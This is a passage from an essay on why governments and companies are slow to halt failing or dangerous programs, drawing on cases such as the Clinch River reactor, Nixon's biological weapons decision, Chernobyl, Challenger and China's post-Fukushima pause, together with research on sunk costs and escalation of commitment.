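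### How Clinch River lost its majority

The League of Conservation Voters, which opposed the reactor, reported in its *1981 Scorecard Vote* (1981) that the expected cost had risen from $700 million in 1970 to $3.2 billion, and that the government had spent more than $1 billion without beginning construction. Even so, the House voted 206 to 186 in July 1981 against cutting the money.

Henry Sokolski campaigned against the Clinch River reactor from inside conservative politics. According to his account, *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (2019), many members of Congress had secured public works for their districts in return for supporting the reactor, and others feared losing theirs if they opposed it. Sokolski won over the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, partly by pointing out that the project was in the home state of Howard Baker, a Republican senator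 whom the foundation's staff disliked. The foundation's *Clinch River* (1982) compared the reactor to the supersonic transport (SST) and warned that such a primitive design might damage confidence in breeder technology. Conservatives could now vote with environmentalists, and the coalition behind the project broke up.

Safety played a part near the end. In 1982 the Energy Department filmed tests in which molten sodium, the reactor's coolant, touched concrete like that of the containment building. The concrete exploded. A steel lining would fix the problem but add hundreds of millions of dollars to the cost, so officials showed the film to their allies in Congress to prepare them for a request for more money. Sokolski was told that several senators changed their votes after hearing about it. The Congressional Budget Office then found that a last plan to finance the project with loan guarantees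 would raise its final cost. In 1983 the Senate rejected further funding by 56 votes to 40, and the 16 former supporters who voted against it decided the result.

Sokolski gives himself a leading role in his account and relies on an unnamed staff member for the story of the film. If the story is right, the danger mattered mostly because it was expensive to fix, and Congress learned of it by accident while the department was asking for money.

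Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, in October 1993, after its estimated cost had risen from about $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion. By then, about $2 billion had been spent and miles of tunnel had been dug. Members wanted to cut the deficit, and the end of the Cold War had weakened the appeal of scientific prestige. Nobody seriously claimed that the machine was dangerous to build. The cancellation shows that Congress can stop a large project during construction, though only by writing off the work already done.

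### Two Soviet programs and their new leaders

The Soviet Union built the N1 rocket to take cosmonauts to the moon. All four test launches failed between 1969 and 1972, and one explosion wrecked the launch pad. Work continued for almost five years after the Americans landed on the moon first, in July 1969. In May 1974 the leadership replaced the chief designer, Vasily Mishin, with Valentin Glushko, who had long opposed the rocket's design. Glushko suspended the N1 almost at once, although engineers had another nearly ready to fly. The failures gave the government a reason to stop, but the work ended only when an opponent of the design took charge.

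The river diversion is the closest Soviet case to a halt over danger. Planners wanted to send part of the flow of northern and Siberian rivers south to irrigate drier parts of Russia and Central Asia. Scientists and prominent writers objected that the scheme might damage land and climate, and they also disputed its economics. In August 1986, 17 months after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and less than four months after the Chernobyl accident, the leadership stopped the work by decree, citing a need for more study of its ecological and economic effects.

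The table lists the change of leader first because critics had raised many of these objections under earlier leaders, who pressed on. But Gorbachev's arrival mattered partly because he gave the critics more room to speak, so the effects of their warnings and his politics are hard to separate. In both Soviet cases, central control protected the program from people who wanted it to end, then made the stop quick once a new person had the power to order it.

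### Plowshare and the radioactive gas

Project Plowshare was an American attempt to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as digging harbours and releasing natural gas from rock. The government set off 27 explosions for it between 1961 and 1973. Digging with bombs threw radioactive debris into the air, and a 1963 treaty banned explosions that sent such debris across national borders. The three gas experiments stayed underground, but they left radioactive material in the gas, which made it very hard to sell.

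In 1974 Colorado, where two of Plowshare's gas experiments had taken place, amended its constitution to require a public vote before any further nuclear explosion. The program's funding ended within about three years. Its economics were also poor, so it might have ended even without any fear of radiation. Danger still counts as a reason because contamination ruined most of the program's commercial prospects. The halt was slow, though, given that radioactive fallout was a familiar problem before the program began.

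### Nixon gives up biological weapons

The American biological weapons program began during the Second World War, with its main laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. By the late 1960s chemical and biological weapons were attracting public criticism. In 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah near an army test of nerve gas, a chemical weapon, and American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. A list of documents in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* shows that Nixon's secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, asked for a review. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, then recommended a study of the whole policy.

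Government departments worked on the study for more than six months, and the President's Science Advisory Committee added advice from outside scientists. The argument was largely about military value. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to retaliate in kind and to continue research to avoid being surprised by an enemy. Critics answered that germs would be of little use on a battlefield because they take days to act, depend on the weather and may infect the wrong people. They also argued that germs added little to nuclear weapons as a deterrent, and that the research itself was dangerous because it could show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon.

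The National Security Council discussed the findings in November, and on the 25th Nixon announced that the United States would give up all methods of biological warfare and limit its research to defence, such as immunisation (Nixon 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). In his written statement he warned that the weapons might cause global epidemics and harm the health of future generations. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Kissinger), the formal order, required an annual review of the remaining research.

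Nixon gave up biological weapons even though field trials in the Pacific during the 1960s had suggested that germs sprayed from aircraft could infect people over very large areas. This is evidence that he was not merely discarding a weapon that did not work. But his treatment of chemical weapons suggests that usefulness also mattered a great deal. He promised not to use lethal chemicals first, yet kept them for retaliation because the military valued them more than biological weapons. The danger of biological weapons was a real reason for the decision, but giving them up required little military sacrifice.

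Nixon's two decisions suggest that central authority does not always lead to caution. He ended the biological weapons program about six months after the review began, without needing a vote in Congress. Sixteen months later he was telephoning senators to save an airliner whose environmental effects were still in dispute. The weapons program was also easier to give up because it was largely secret and employed far fewer people than a major aircraft project, so few members of Congress had jobs to defend.

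Nixon's order had left open whether it covered toxins, which are poisons that living things make, and he extended the ban to them in February 1970. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Part of Fort Detrick became a cancer research centre, and a production site at Pine Bluff in Arkansas became a laboratory for studying toxic substances. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Byron, 2012), an article for the Richard Nixon Foundation, calls the cancer centre the country's leading one. The conversions gave some of the staff new work. The army also kept a laboratory at Detrick for defensive research, so it retained much of the knowledge needed to restart the weapons program.

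Nixon's decision helped prepare the way for the Biological Weapons Convention, which he sent to the Senate in August 1972. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly expanded its own program. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin that Nixon had ordered destroyed five years earlier.

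## Why is a program hard to stop once money and careers depend on it?

The nuclear-powered aircraft programme continued for about four years after a clear warning that it had lost its purpose, and the Clinch River reactor project continued for eight. Jobs in congressional districts explain part of the delay. Psychologists also point to escalation of commitment, the tendency of people who choose a course of action to put more into it when it goes badly, because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. Economists and historians have looked instead at how organisations raise and spend money, which can keep a bad project going even if everyone involved reasons well. Replacing the director may solve the problem if it stems from the director's reluctance to admit a mistake, but not if it stems from the funding.

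### The person who made the first choice

The organisational psychologist Barry Staw started this line of research in 1976 with an experiment published as *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. He had 240 business students play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development, and the other half read that a predecessor had already chosen. To make the students who chose feel responsible, Staw also had them write their names on every page of the materials (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025, *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*).

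Staw then showed everyone five years of invented results, in which the chosen division either recovered or kept declining, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two divisions. Failure led students to give the chosen division more money mainly when they had picked it themselves. Students who had picked a division and watched it fail gave it $13.1 million on average, while the other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $9.5 million.

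Later researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the condition in which people's own first choice had turned out badly and found no escalation. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation bias*, made seven comparisons using advertising and product-design decisions and found little sign of escalation. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), gave Staw's scenario in Polish to 365 people, who put more money into whichever division was doing well, no matter who had chosen it. Unlike Staw, they didn't have participants write a short justification of their first choice. If the urge to justify oneself drives the effect, leaving this out may have weakened it.

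Other results are more favourable to Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used experimental economics methods and found that people responded differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and the news came with a financial loss. The most recent attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports "partial support" for Staw. I would not call the effect established, because it seems to be small or to depend on conditions that nobody has identified.

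 Personal responsibility alone therefore cannot explain why governments take years to end failing programs.

Outside the laboratory, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that banks recognised and wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers changed. New managers also have a selfish reason to declare losses early, while they can still blame their predecessors. The government cases loosely fit the bank finding, since Kennedy, Nixon and Glushko each ended a program that someone else had begun. But Nixon also fought for a supersonic airliner that Kennedy had started, so new leaders do not always want to end the programs they inherit.

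### Money already spent

In November 1981 Congress was reviewing the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project in the American South. Senator Denton argued that ending it after spending $1.1 billion would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) opens with his remark as an example of mistaken economic reasoning. A sunk cost is one that no later decision can recover, so the senators should have asked only whether the finished canal would be worth the money they had yet to spend.

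Arkes and Blumer gave students two versions of the same choice. In one, the student runs an airline that has spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. When the project is 90% complete, a rival starts selling a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the money to finish the project. In the other version, the airline has spent nothing on the plane, and an employee suggests using the last $1 million of the research budget to build it. Of 60 students, 10 agreed.

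The spending also affected the students' forecasts. A separate group that had already invested estimated the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 for those who had not. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism caused people to continue or people became optimistic to justify continuing. Either way, a government that asks a program's own managers whether to continue should expect an optimistic answer.

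The plane experiment has a weakness, because a project that is 90% paid for is also 90% finished. Conlon and Garland (1993) varied the two separately and found that closeness to completion mattered, while the amount already spent did not. Two of Arkes and Blumer's other tests avoid the problem:

- They sold theatre season tickets at random prices. People who paid the full $15 used 4.1 tickets over the first five plays, while those who got a discount used 3.3. The difference disappeared in the second half of the season.
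- They asked students to choose between two ski trips that fell on the same weekend, after paying for both. In the first run, 33 of 61 chose the trip they expected to enjoy less, because it had cost more. In a later run about a third did so, and students who had just studied sunk costs in an economics course did no better than the rest.

More recently, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery ticket and then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. About 23% refused. Roughly a third of the effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own. The sunk-cost effect, sometimes called the Concorde effect after the airliner, thus has better support than Staw's finding about responsibility. With real stakes, though, it is weaker than the plane story suggests.

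Officials may also have good career reasons to honour sunk costs. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision makers who put in more money after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident. Without an earlier investment, the ratings reversed. An official who keeps a failing program going may therefore be protecting a reputation while wasting public money. Groves told Patterson something close to this in March 1945.

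Some sponsors count on a project being hard to stop once money has been spent on it. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who said the trick was to start building new plants before opponents noticed. By the time opponents challenged the licence, the executive said, the industry would have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody would stop the project.

Most of these experiments test people alone, but committees run large programs. Barkett and colleagues tried Staw's task on o4-mini, an OpenAI language model from 2025, both alone and in pairs. Alone, the model gave only $4.7 million of the $20 million to a failing division it had chosen, far less than Staw's students gave. When two copies discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy had the final say and the other only advised. A test of one old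 model playing a role can't establish how ministries behave, but it suggests that a decision maker who stops readily alone may not do so in a group.

### Technological momentum

An organisation can overspend on a project even when nobody in it makes a mistake. In *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988) built a computer model of how organisations commit further resources to a project. The modelled organisation kept investing after costs exceeded benefits, although the model contained no decision errors.

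The historian Thomas Hughes described something similar in real industries and called it technological momentum. While a technology is young, people can shape it easily because few of them depend on it. As it grows, it acquires specialised machines, engineers trained to run them, and companies and agencies that depend on its income. These engineers and organisations look for new uses for what they already have, and society increasingly adapts to the technology instead of shaping it.

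In a 1969 study of the German chemical industry, Hughes argued that IG Farben's commitment to the technology for making petrol from coal had helped draw the company towards the Nazi state. Before the First World War, BASF learned to make ammonia by combining nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure. After the war its experienced staff and costly equipment had too little to do, so it applied the same methods to methanol and then to making petrol from coal, by which time it had merged into IG Farben. When oil became cheap, the synthetic petrol could not compete. In December 1933 IG Farben signed a contract in which Hitler's government guaranteed the price of its petrol.

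The momentum in this case built up inside a private company. When the market would no longer pay for the work, the company found a government that would. Private ownership therefore offers only limited protection against projects that continue after they have lost their purpose, at least where a state can be persuaded to fund them.

Momentum is more useful for describing what happened to a program than for predicting it, because it is easy to judge whether a program had momentum by whether it continued. The Soviet N1 rocket had factories and trained engineers behind it, and Glushko still stopped it almost at once. Hughes himself thought that a large system could change direction if several of its parts came under pressure together, and by 1974 the N1 had lost both the Moon race and its protector.

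### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need to change a technology, so much else depends on it that change is expensive and slow. This is known as Collingridge's dilemma, or the dilemma of control.

Collingridge's claim that a technology's dangers are unknown early on doesn't always hold. People foresaw both the nuclear arms race and Project Plowshare's fallout early, and the work went ahead anyway. But where the danger is unknown, his argument is strong, and it applies to both states and markets.

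Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people could correct after discovering a mistake. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. In *The Management of Scale* (1992) he listed four features that make a technology inflexible: large units, long lead times, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. Projects with these features give little feedback until most of the money is spent. National missions tend to have several of them because governments usually take on a mission when the work is too big for anyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo's proposed speed limit follows similar reasoning.

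### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai identified another reason why states find it hard to stop a program. He observed that socialist state companies rarely closed, however much money they lost. The government rescued them with subsidies, tax relief or easy credit. Managers expected the rescue, so they had little reason to avoid losses. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint, as opposed to a hard one, under which a company must cover its costs or close.

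Kornai attributed much of this to the state's paternalism. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin (1995) showed that the same thing can happen without kindness or political favour, simply because a funder cannot resist finishing a project it should never have started.

Suppose a project has two stages that cost 10 each, and the first stage shows that the finished project would return only 13. Nobody would have funded it knowing this, because it loses 7 overall. But once the first 10 is spent, spending another 10 to get 13 gains 3, so a single central funder does better by continuing. The funder continues because it ignores the money already spent, as Arkes and Blumer recommend, so this is not the sunk-cost error.

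If proposers benefit from seeing a project through and know that the funder will always pay for the second stage, they will propose poor projects as well as good ones. The funder would like to threaten to stop, but proposers will not believe the threat because they can work out that the funder will keep paying.

Now suppose that the first funder has no money left and must bring in another for the second stage. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the first funder supervises the work. Because it must share the return with the new funder, it supervises less carefully, and the project earns less. If the second stage costs 10 but would now return only 9, continuing would lose 1, so the funders stop, and their threat to stop is believable.

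Under separate funding, each poor project that is started loses 10, the cost of its first stage, whereas the central funder lost only 7. Separate funding therefore loses less on poor projects only if it discourages more than three in ten of them. It can also stop good projects that take a long time to become profitable, as Dewatripont and Maskin acknowledged.

Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu (1998) applied the idea to research. A funder that knows it will struggle to stop bad projects has a reason to inspect projects more carefully before they start. The resulting bureaucracy delays innovation and turns away some promising ideas. Separate funders can let more projects begin and drop the poor ones later. Central funding is at its greatest disadvantage when nobody can judge a project in advance, because inspection then achieves little.

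If Qian and Xu are right, the best time for a state to stop a dangerous program is before it begins. A crash program such as the Manhattan Project lacks that safeguard because the government skips the slow inspection to save time.

### When dangerous work pays

Suppose that finishing the project would also do an expected harm of 5 to outsiders. Finishing it would then be worth 13 − 10 − 5 = −2 to society, but still 3 to a funder who ignores the harm. The table adds a project that would return 14 even to separate funders.

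| Who decides on the second stage | Return | Cost | Harm the funder counts | Gain from finishing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central funder, ignoring harm | 13 | 10 | 0 | +3 | Finish |
| Separate funders, poor project | 9 | 10 | 0 | −1 | Stop |
| One central funder, counting harm | 13 | 10 | 5 | −2 | Stop |
| Separate funders, profitable project | 14 | 10 | 0 | +4 | Finish, though society loses 1 |

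Separate funders stop a project because it loses money, but they finish a profitable one even if it does more harm than good. A hard budget constraint therefore protects against waste but does not by itself stop dangerous work that is profitable. Having many funders may even increase the danger because of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic funder decides for all if any one of them can go ahead alone.

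A government has more reason than a company to count harm to its own citizens. It may therefore be worse than a company at ending useless work and better at ending profitable but dangerous work. But a government can also ignore harm, especially if it falls on foreigners or comes long after the next election, and secrecy makes this easier. A law that charges companies for the harm has the same effect as counting it. With a charge of 5, the funder in the first row would lose 2 by finishing and would stop.

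### Do companies drop weak drugs sooner?

Drug development is a good test of whether markets are better at stopping programs, because companies decide after each phase of clinical trials whether to pay for the next. Phase I mostly tests safety in a small number of people, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase III is a large and expensive trial. Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein (2004) studied 235 cancer drug candidates that publicly traded companies put into trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies with young ones that had not yet successfully developed a drug.

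The young companies were more likely than mature ones to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II. Their drugs had much less promising results there, and were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval. One would expect this if young companies were continuing with drugs that a mature company would have dropped.

Worse drugs could explain the young companies' poor results, but not why they were more willing to continue after Phase I, unless the early trials hid the drugs' weakness. Guedj and Scharfstein also found that the gap was larger among young companies with plenty of cash. They concluded that managers with only one viable drug were reluctant to abandon it, even when doing so would have been better for shareholders. Until the cash runs out, such a manager is in much the same position as the head of a state company that expects a rescue.

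All these companies were private and faced competition, so ownership cannot explain why some stopped more readily than others. Having another project to turn to can explain the difference, because a manager at a mature company who drops a drug still has a job and other drugs to develop, while a manager at a young company may have neither.

Some government programs also seem to have been easier to stop when there was other research to turn to. When the nuclear-powered aircraft and biological weapons programs ended, some staff had other research to move to, whereas Clinch River's managers had cut the other breeder research they might have fallen back on. These are only a few cases and none isolates the effect, but they suggest that a state agency with a single mission would find it as hard to stop as a company with a single drug.

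The drug evidence has an important limit as a guide to how companies respond to danger. Guedj and Scharfstein studied drugs that were unlikely to work, where a company that continues loses its own money. They did not study drugs that would be profitable but harm outsiders. A mature company that drops a weak cancer drug also usually moves its people to another drug. An AI company with several models in development could likewise abandon one that behaved badly and keep building the others just as fast.

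## Do state programs stop at early warnings or only after an accident?

Managers have often waited for an accident before stopping a program that endangers other people. They have less reason to stop than a company dropping a weak drug, which is mostly saving its own money. Engineers found the faults behind the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger years in advance, but nobody with enough authority acted until people had died. Boeing, a private company, also waited until people had died to fix its 737 MAX airliner. NASA did stop early in 1990 and 2002, when it grounded the shuttle over faults that had hurt nobody.

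### Chernobyl's emergency shutdown

The Soviet RBMK reactor used graphite to sustain a chain reaction and boiling water to carry away the heat. When more of the water turned to steam, the reaction could speed up and make still more steam. The emergency shutdown system could also raise the power for several seconds before lowering it. Most control rods had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When operators lowered rods that had been fully raised, this graphite replaced water at the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up.

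*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, is the main international account, written by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It includes the report of a Soviet inquiry led by Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl. The inquiry found that planners had ranked the RBMK worst of three reactor designs for the site on engineering and economic grounds. Two ministries still chose it in 1969 because they could get the equipment more easily. In an interview with Nuclear Engineering International, Steinberg added that the government wanted nuclear power quickly so that it could export more oil and gas.

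The first RBMK plant, at Leningrad, had an accident in November 1975 that destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. But in May 1976 the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for both the reactor's design and nuclear weapons, set up a commission on RBMK safety. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. No RBMK got one until after Chernobyl, and nobody told operators at the other plants the actual cause of the Leningrad accident.

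Operators did receive a new rule requiring them to shut down the reactor if the reserve of control rods in the core fell below the equivalent of 15 rods. According to Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly distributed through the core. The reactor's documentation contained no warning that, with too small a reserve, an emergency shutdown could increase power instead of reducing it.

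In late 1983, engineers measured this effect while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4, which exploded two and a half years later. The chief designer wrote to the other RBMK plants about it and promised to change the rods and to limit how many of them operators could fully raise. Neither change happened, apparently because many in the industry thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. Secrecy alone cannot explain the failure, since the designer had informed the plants.

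The secret police, the KGB (1979), also sent a warning. Then under Yuri Andropov, it told the Communist Party's Central Committee about misaligned pillars and damaged waterproofing at Chernobyl's second reactor, and the committee filed the report away. In *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*, written four years later when Andropov was leading the country, the Moscow KGB officer Samoilov (1983) named Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl as the most dangerous plants because it was impractical to add a protective shell to their reactors. The KGB could warn the country's leaders without going through the nuclear ministry, but it reported defects that an outsider could see. Discovering the problem with the rods took reactor physicists, and most of them worked for the ministry.

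On 26 April 1986, during a test of the backup power supply, operators at Chernobyl ran Unit 4 at very low power with a reserve of only six to eight control rods. They pressed the emergency button to insert the rods and shut the reactor down, and seconds later it exploded. The IAEA's advisers were not certain what started the power surge, but they thought inserting the rods had probably been a decisive factor. They still criticised the operators for breaking the rule that required a reserve of at least 15 rods and for changing the test on the spot.

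Within six weeks of the Chernobyl explosion, officials announced the main safety improvements, including extra neutron absorbers and a larger reserve of control rods. They could move this fast because the designers had known for years what needed changing. According to notes published as *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), the investigating commission advised the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, on 3 July to start no more RBMK stations but to finish six reactors already under construction. Builders completed only one of the six. The existing reactors kept running with modifications, and the last one at Chernobyl closed in 2000.

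The Politburo knew by July that the design was partly to blame (Savranskaya 2020, *Top Secret Chernobyl*), but at a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts put almost all the blame on the operators. The IAEA's advisers accepted this at first and shifted the emphasis to the design only in 1992.

### The O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against hot gas. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had calculated that the joint would close under load, but a pressure test in 1977 showed that it opened. That October, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. A memo in January 1978 warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure", and another followed a year later. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential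 Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found no reply to either memo.

Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in a space shuttle booster during a flight in November 1981. A year later, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, so the failure of the primary ring alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required the joint to survive a single failure, but headquarters waived that requirement in March 1983, about a week before the next launch. The official who signed the waiver later recalled that people in the program considered the booster "probably one of the least worrisome things we had".

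NASA's safety check then made the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the joints to test the seals. They raised the pressure because the putty that protected the rings could hide a leak, but the higher pressure left holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach the rings. In the joints at the boosters' nozzles, problems occurred on 12% of flights at the lowest test pressure, 56% at double that pressure and 88% at four times it. NASA and Thiokol both knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure because they feared that a weaker test would miss a bad seal.

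Thiokol justified flying with damaged rings by calculating a safety margin. It estimated that hot gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. The estimate was valid only if the ring had sealed to begin with. In April 1985 a nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches because it had never sealed, and only the backup ring, which was also damaged, held back the gas. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then placed a formal constraint on further launches but waived it before every flight. His superiors apparently did not know about the constraint.

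Cold weather made the rings stiff. Thiokol tested how well a ring could stay in contact with the metal as a gap opened. At 100°F it stayed in contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when engineers ended the test after ten minutes. In July 1985, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president that a failure could kill people.

That August, NASA headquarters received a briefing on the joints. It described the lack of a good backup seal as "most critical" but included advice that it was safe to continue flying if the joints passed certain checks. Officials at headquarters therefore received part of the warning, along with advice that gave them no reason to act on it.

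On 27 January 1986 Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Marshall's managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The people who made the final decision did not know about the dispute, and the Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Challenger took off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

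NASA flew no shuttles for 32 months, until September 1988. During that time engineers redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring, heaters and a metal lip to stop it opening. NASA set up a separate safety office and gave astronauts more management jobs. President Reagan took most commercial satellites off the shuttle, which eased the pressure to launch. NASA replaced the joint eleven years after the test that exposed the fault.

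### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA gradually came to accept damage to the shuttle's O-rings, and that managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. When hot gas first damaged an O-ring, engineers treated it as a departure from the design. They studied it and decided that the risk was acceptable, and the next flights came back safely. The next time they saw damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design, which had allowed for none. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. It can happen even when people follow the proper procedures at each step and believe that they are being careful.

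*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Rogers Commission's harsher verdict that managers knew or should have known about the hazard and failed to tell senior officials or act promptly. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that Vaughan's explanation replaced power with culture. On the night before the launch, the engineers had not normalized the danger, and managers overruled them.

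Each account seems right about a different period. Vaughan explains well why NASA kept flying from 1981 to 1984, when few people at any level thought the joint was about to fail. By the summer of 1985, Boisjoly and others had stopped accepting the damage, and from then on Perrow's explanation fits better.

A more general worry about Vaughan's idea is that engineers have to revise their expectations as they learn, and normalization may be a name for learning that later turned out badly. NASA's conduct in 2002 is some evidence that the idea has real content, because NASA stopped flying over a new problem but not over one that everyone in the program was used to. That June, inspectors found tiny cracks in metal liners inside the shuttles' fuel lines, and NASA grounded the fleet for about four months. In October, insulating foam broke off a fuel tank and hit a booster, as foam had hit shuttles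 on many earlier flights, and NASA kept flying. In January 2003, foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts.

### Why bad news does not reach the top

Vaughan mainly explains how the people closest to a problem come to accept it. A warning can also fail to reach the person in charge, even if those people still take it seriously.

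Secrecy is the simplest reason state programs don't stop at early warnings. Viktor Bryukhanov, who had run Chernobyl since 1970, told the Politburo in July 1986 that he had not known about the similar accident at Leningrad in 1975. He also did not know why the 15-rod rule existed. Outsiders could not correct the designers either, because until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry that designed the reactor. Secrecy also shielded the Soviet biological weapons program from critics.

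Schedules and pay discourage people from passing on bad news. Bryukhanov, Chernobyl's director, earned a double salary for meeting his electricity quota, and his employees' pay also depended on output. NASA planned about 15 shuttle flights for 1986, after nine the year before, and could not have flown that many if it had grounded the fleet to redesign a joint.

People also learn from what happens to those who speak up. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had opposed the Challenger launch, lost many of his responsibilities after he told the Rogers Commission about the argument the night before the launch. Under pressure from Congress, Thiokol restored him and put him in charge of redesigning the booster joint. Soviet courts sentenced Chernobyl's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, and two senior colleagues to ten years in labour camps, but never tried the reactor's designers. These punishments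 came after the accidents, so they do not prove that fear kept anyone quiet beforehand, but they would have made other engineers more hesitant to speak up later.

Powerful rulers have particular trouble learning the truth. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma", in which the more a ruler can punish people, the less he can trust their expressions of support. By the same reasoning, he can trust them less to report bad news. In July 1986 Gorbachev demanded to know why the Politburo had first learned of the radioactive cloud from Chernobyl from the Swedes, and an official replied that his staff had reported it immediately. Alexander Meshkov, a deputy minister in the ministry responsible for the reactor's design, insisted that the reactor was safe if operators followed the rules. Gorbachev complained that he had been hearing this for 30 years. He could dismiss Meshkov,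 but he needed physicists to judge the reactor, and many of the best worked for Meshkov's ministry.

A free press and congressional oversight protected NASA less than one might expect in a democracy. For eight years before the Challenger accident, the argument about the shuttle's booster joint stayed almost entirely inside NASA and Thiokol. Most outside scrutiny came after the accident, when a public inquiry could question engineers under oath and publish their memos.

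### China's pause after Fukushima

An earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011. Five days later, China's cabinet, the State Council, suspended approvals for new nuclear plants and ordered inspections of existing ones, according to Caixin's *China Suspends Nuclear Power Plant Approval* (2011). The International Business Times' *China suspends nuclear program in wake of Japan crisis* reported that the suspension included projects where preliminary work had begun. China had 13 working reactors, 27 under construction and plans for 70 more, according to Physics Today's *China suspends approval of new nuclear power plants* (2011).

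The order mainly stopped new projects. Work on the 27 reactors under construction largely continued, and at least two began supplying electricity before the end of 2011. Inspectors finished their checks that August and told the media they had found no major violations, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *China responds to Fukushima* (2012).

But the review was more than a formality. In February 2012 the State Council declined to approve the inspection report and a new safety plan and asked for changes, a decision the Belfer Center's *China's Nuclear Energy Industry One Year After Fukushima* called surprising. It lifted the suspension in October 2012, after 19 months, but would now approve only a "small number" of projects each year, all with newer "third-generation" designs that have better safety features, as World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy* reported.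 It also restricted new plants to the coast, according to Yurman's *China restarts approvals of new nuclear reactor construction projects* (2012). Developers had already prepared several inland sites, and more than a decade later the government had still not let them build reactors there.

How much the pause after Fukushima slowed China's nuclear growth depends on which target is used for comparison. China's official 2007 plan called for 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020, and before Fukushima the country was on course to reach that by 2015, according to the NRDC's *China moves to strengthen nuclear safety standards*. Officials were discussing 70 gigawatts or more for 2020. After the review they settled on 58, below those ambitions but above the formal target, and China finished 2020 with about 50. Busby (2011), in *Time for a Safety Check*, called the suspension merely a "strategic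 pause", which describes the national program well but not the inland plants.

In 2009, two years before Fukushima, the head of China's nuclear safety regulator, Li Ganjie, warned publicly that expanding too fast could threaten construction quality and plant safety. China kept approving new reactors until the accident, then suspended approvals. Fukushima made the danger vivid, and because it happened in Japan, Chinese officials could stop without admitting a mistake. Suspending approvals also cost far less than abandoning half-built reactors would have.

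### Two crashes of the 737 MAX

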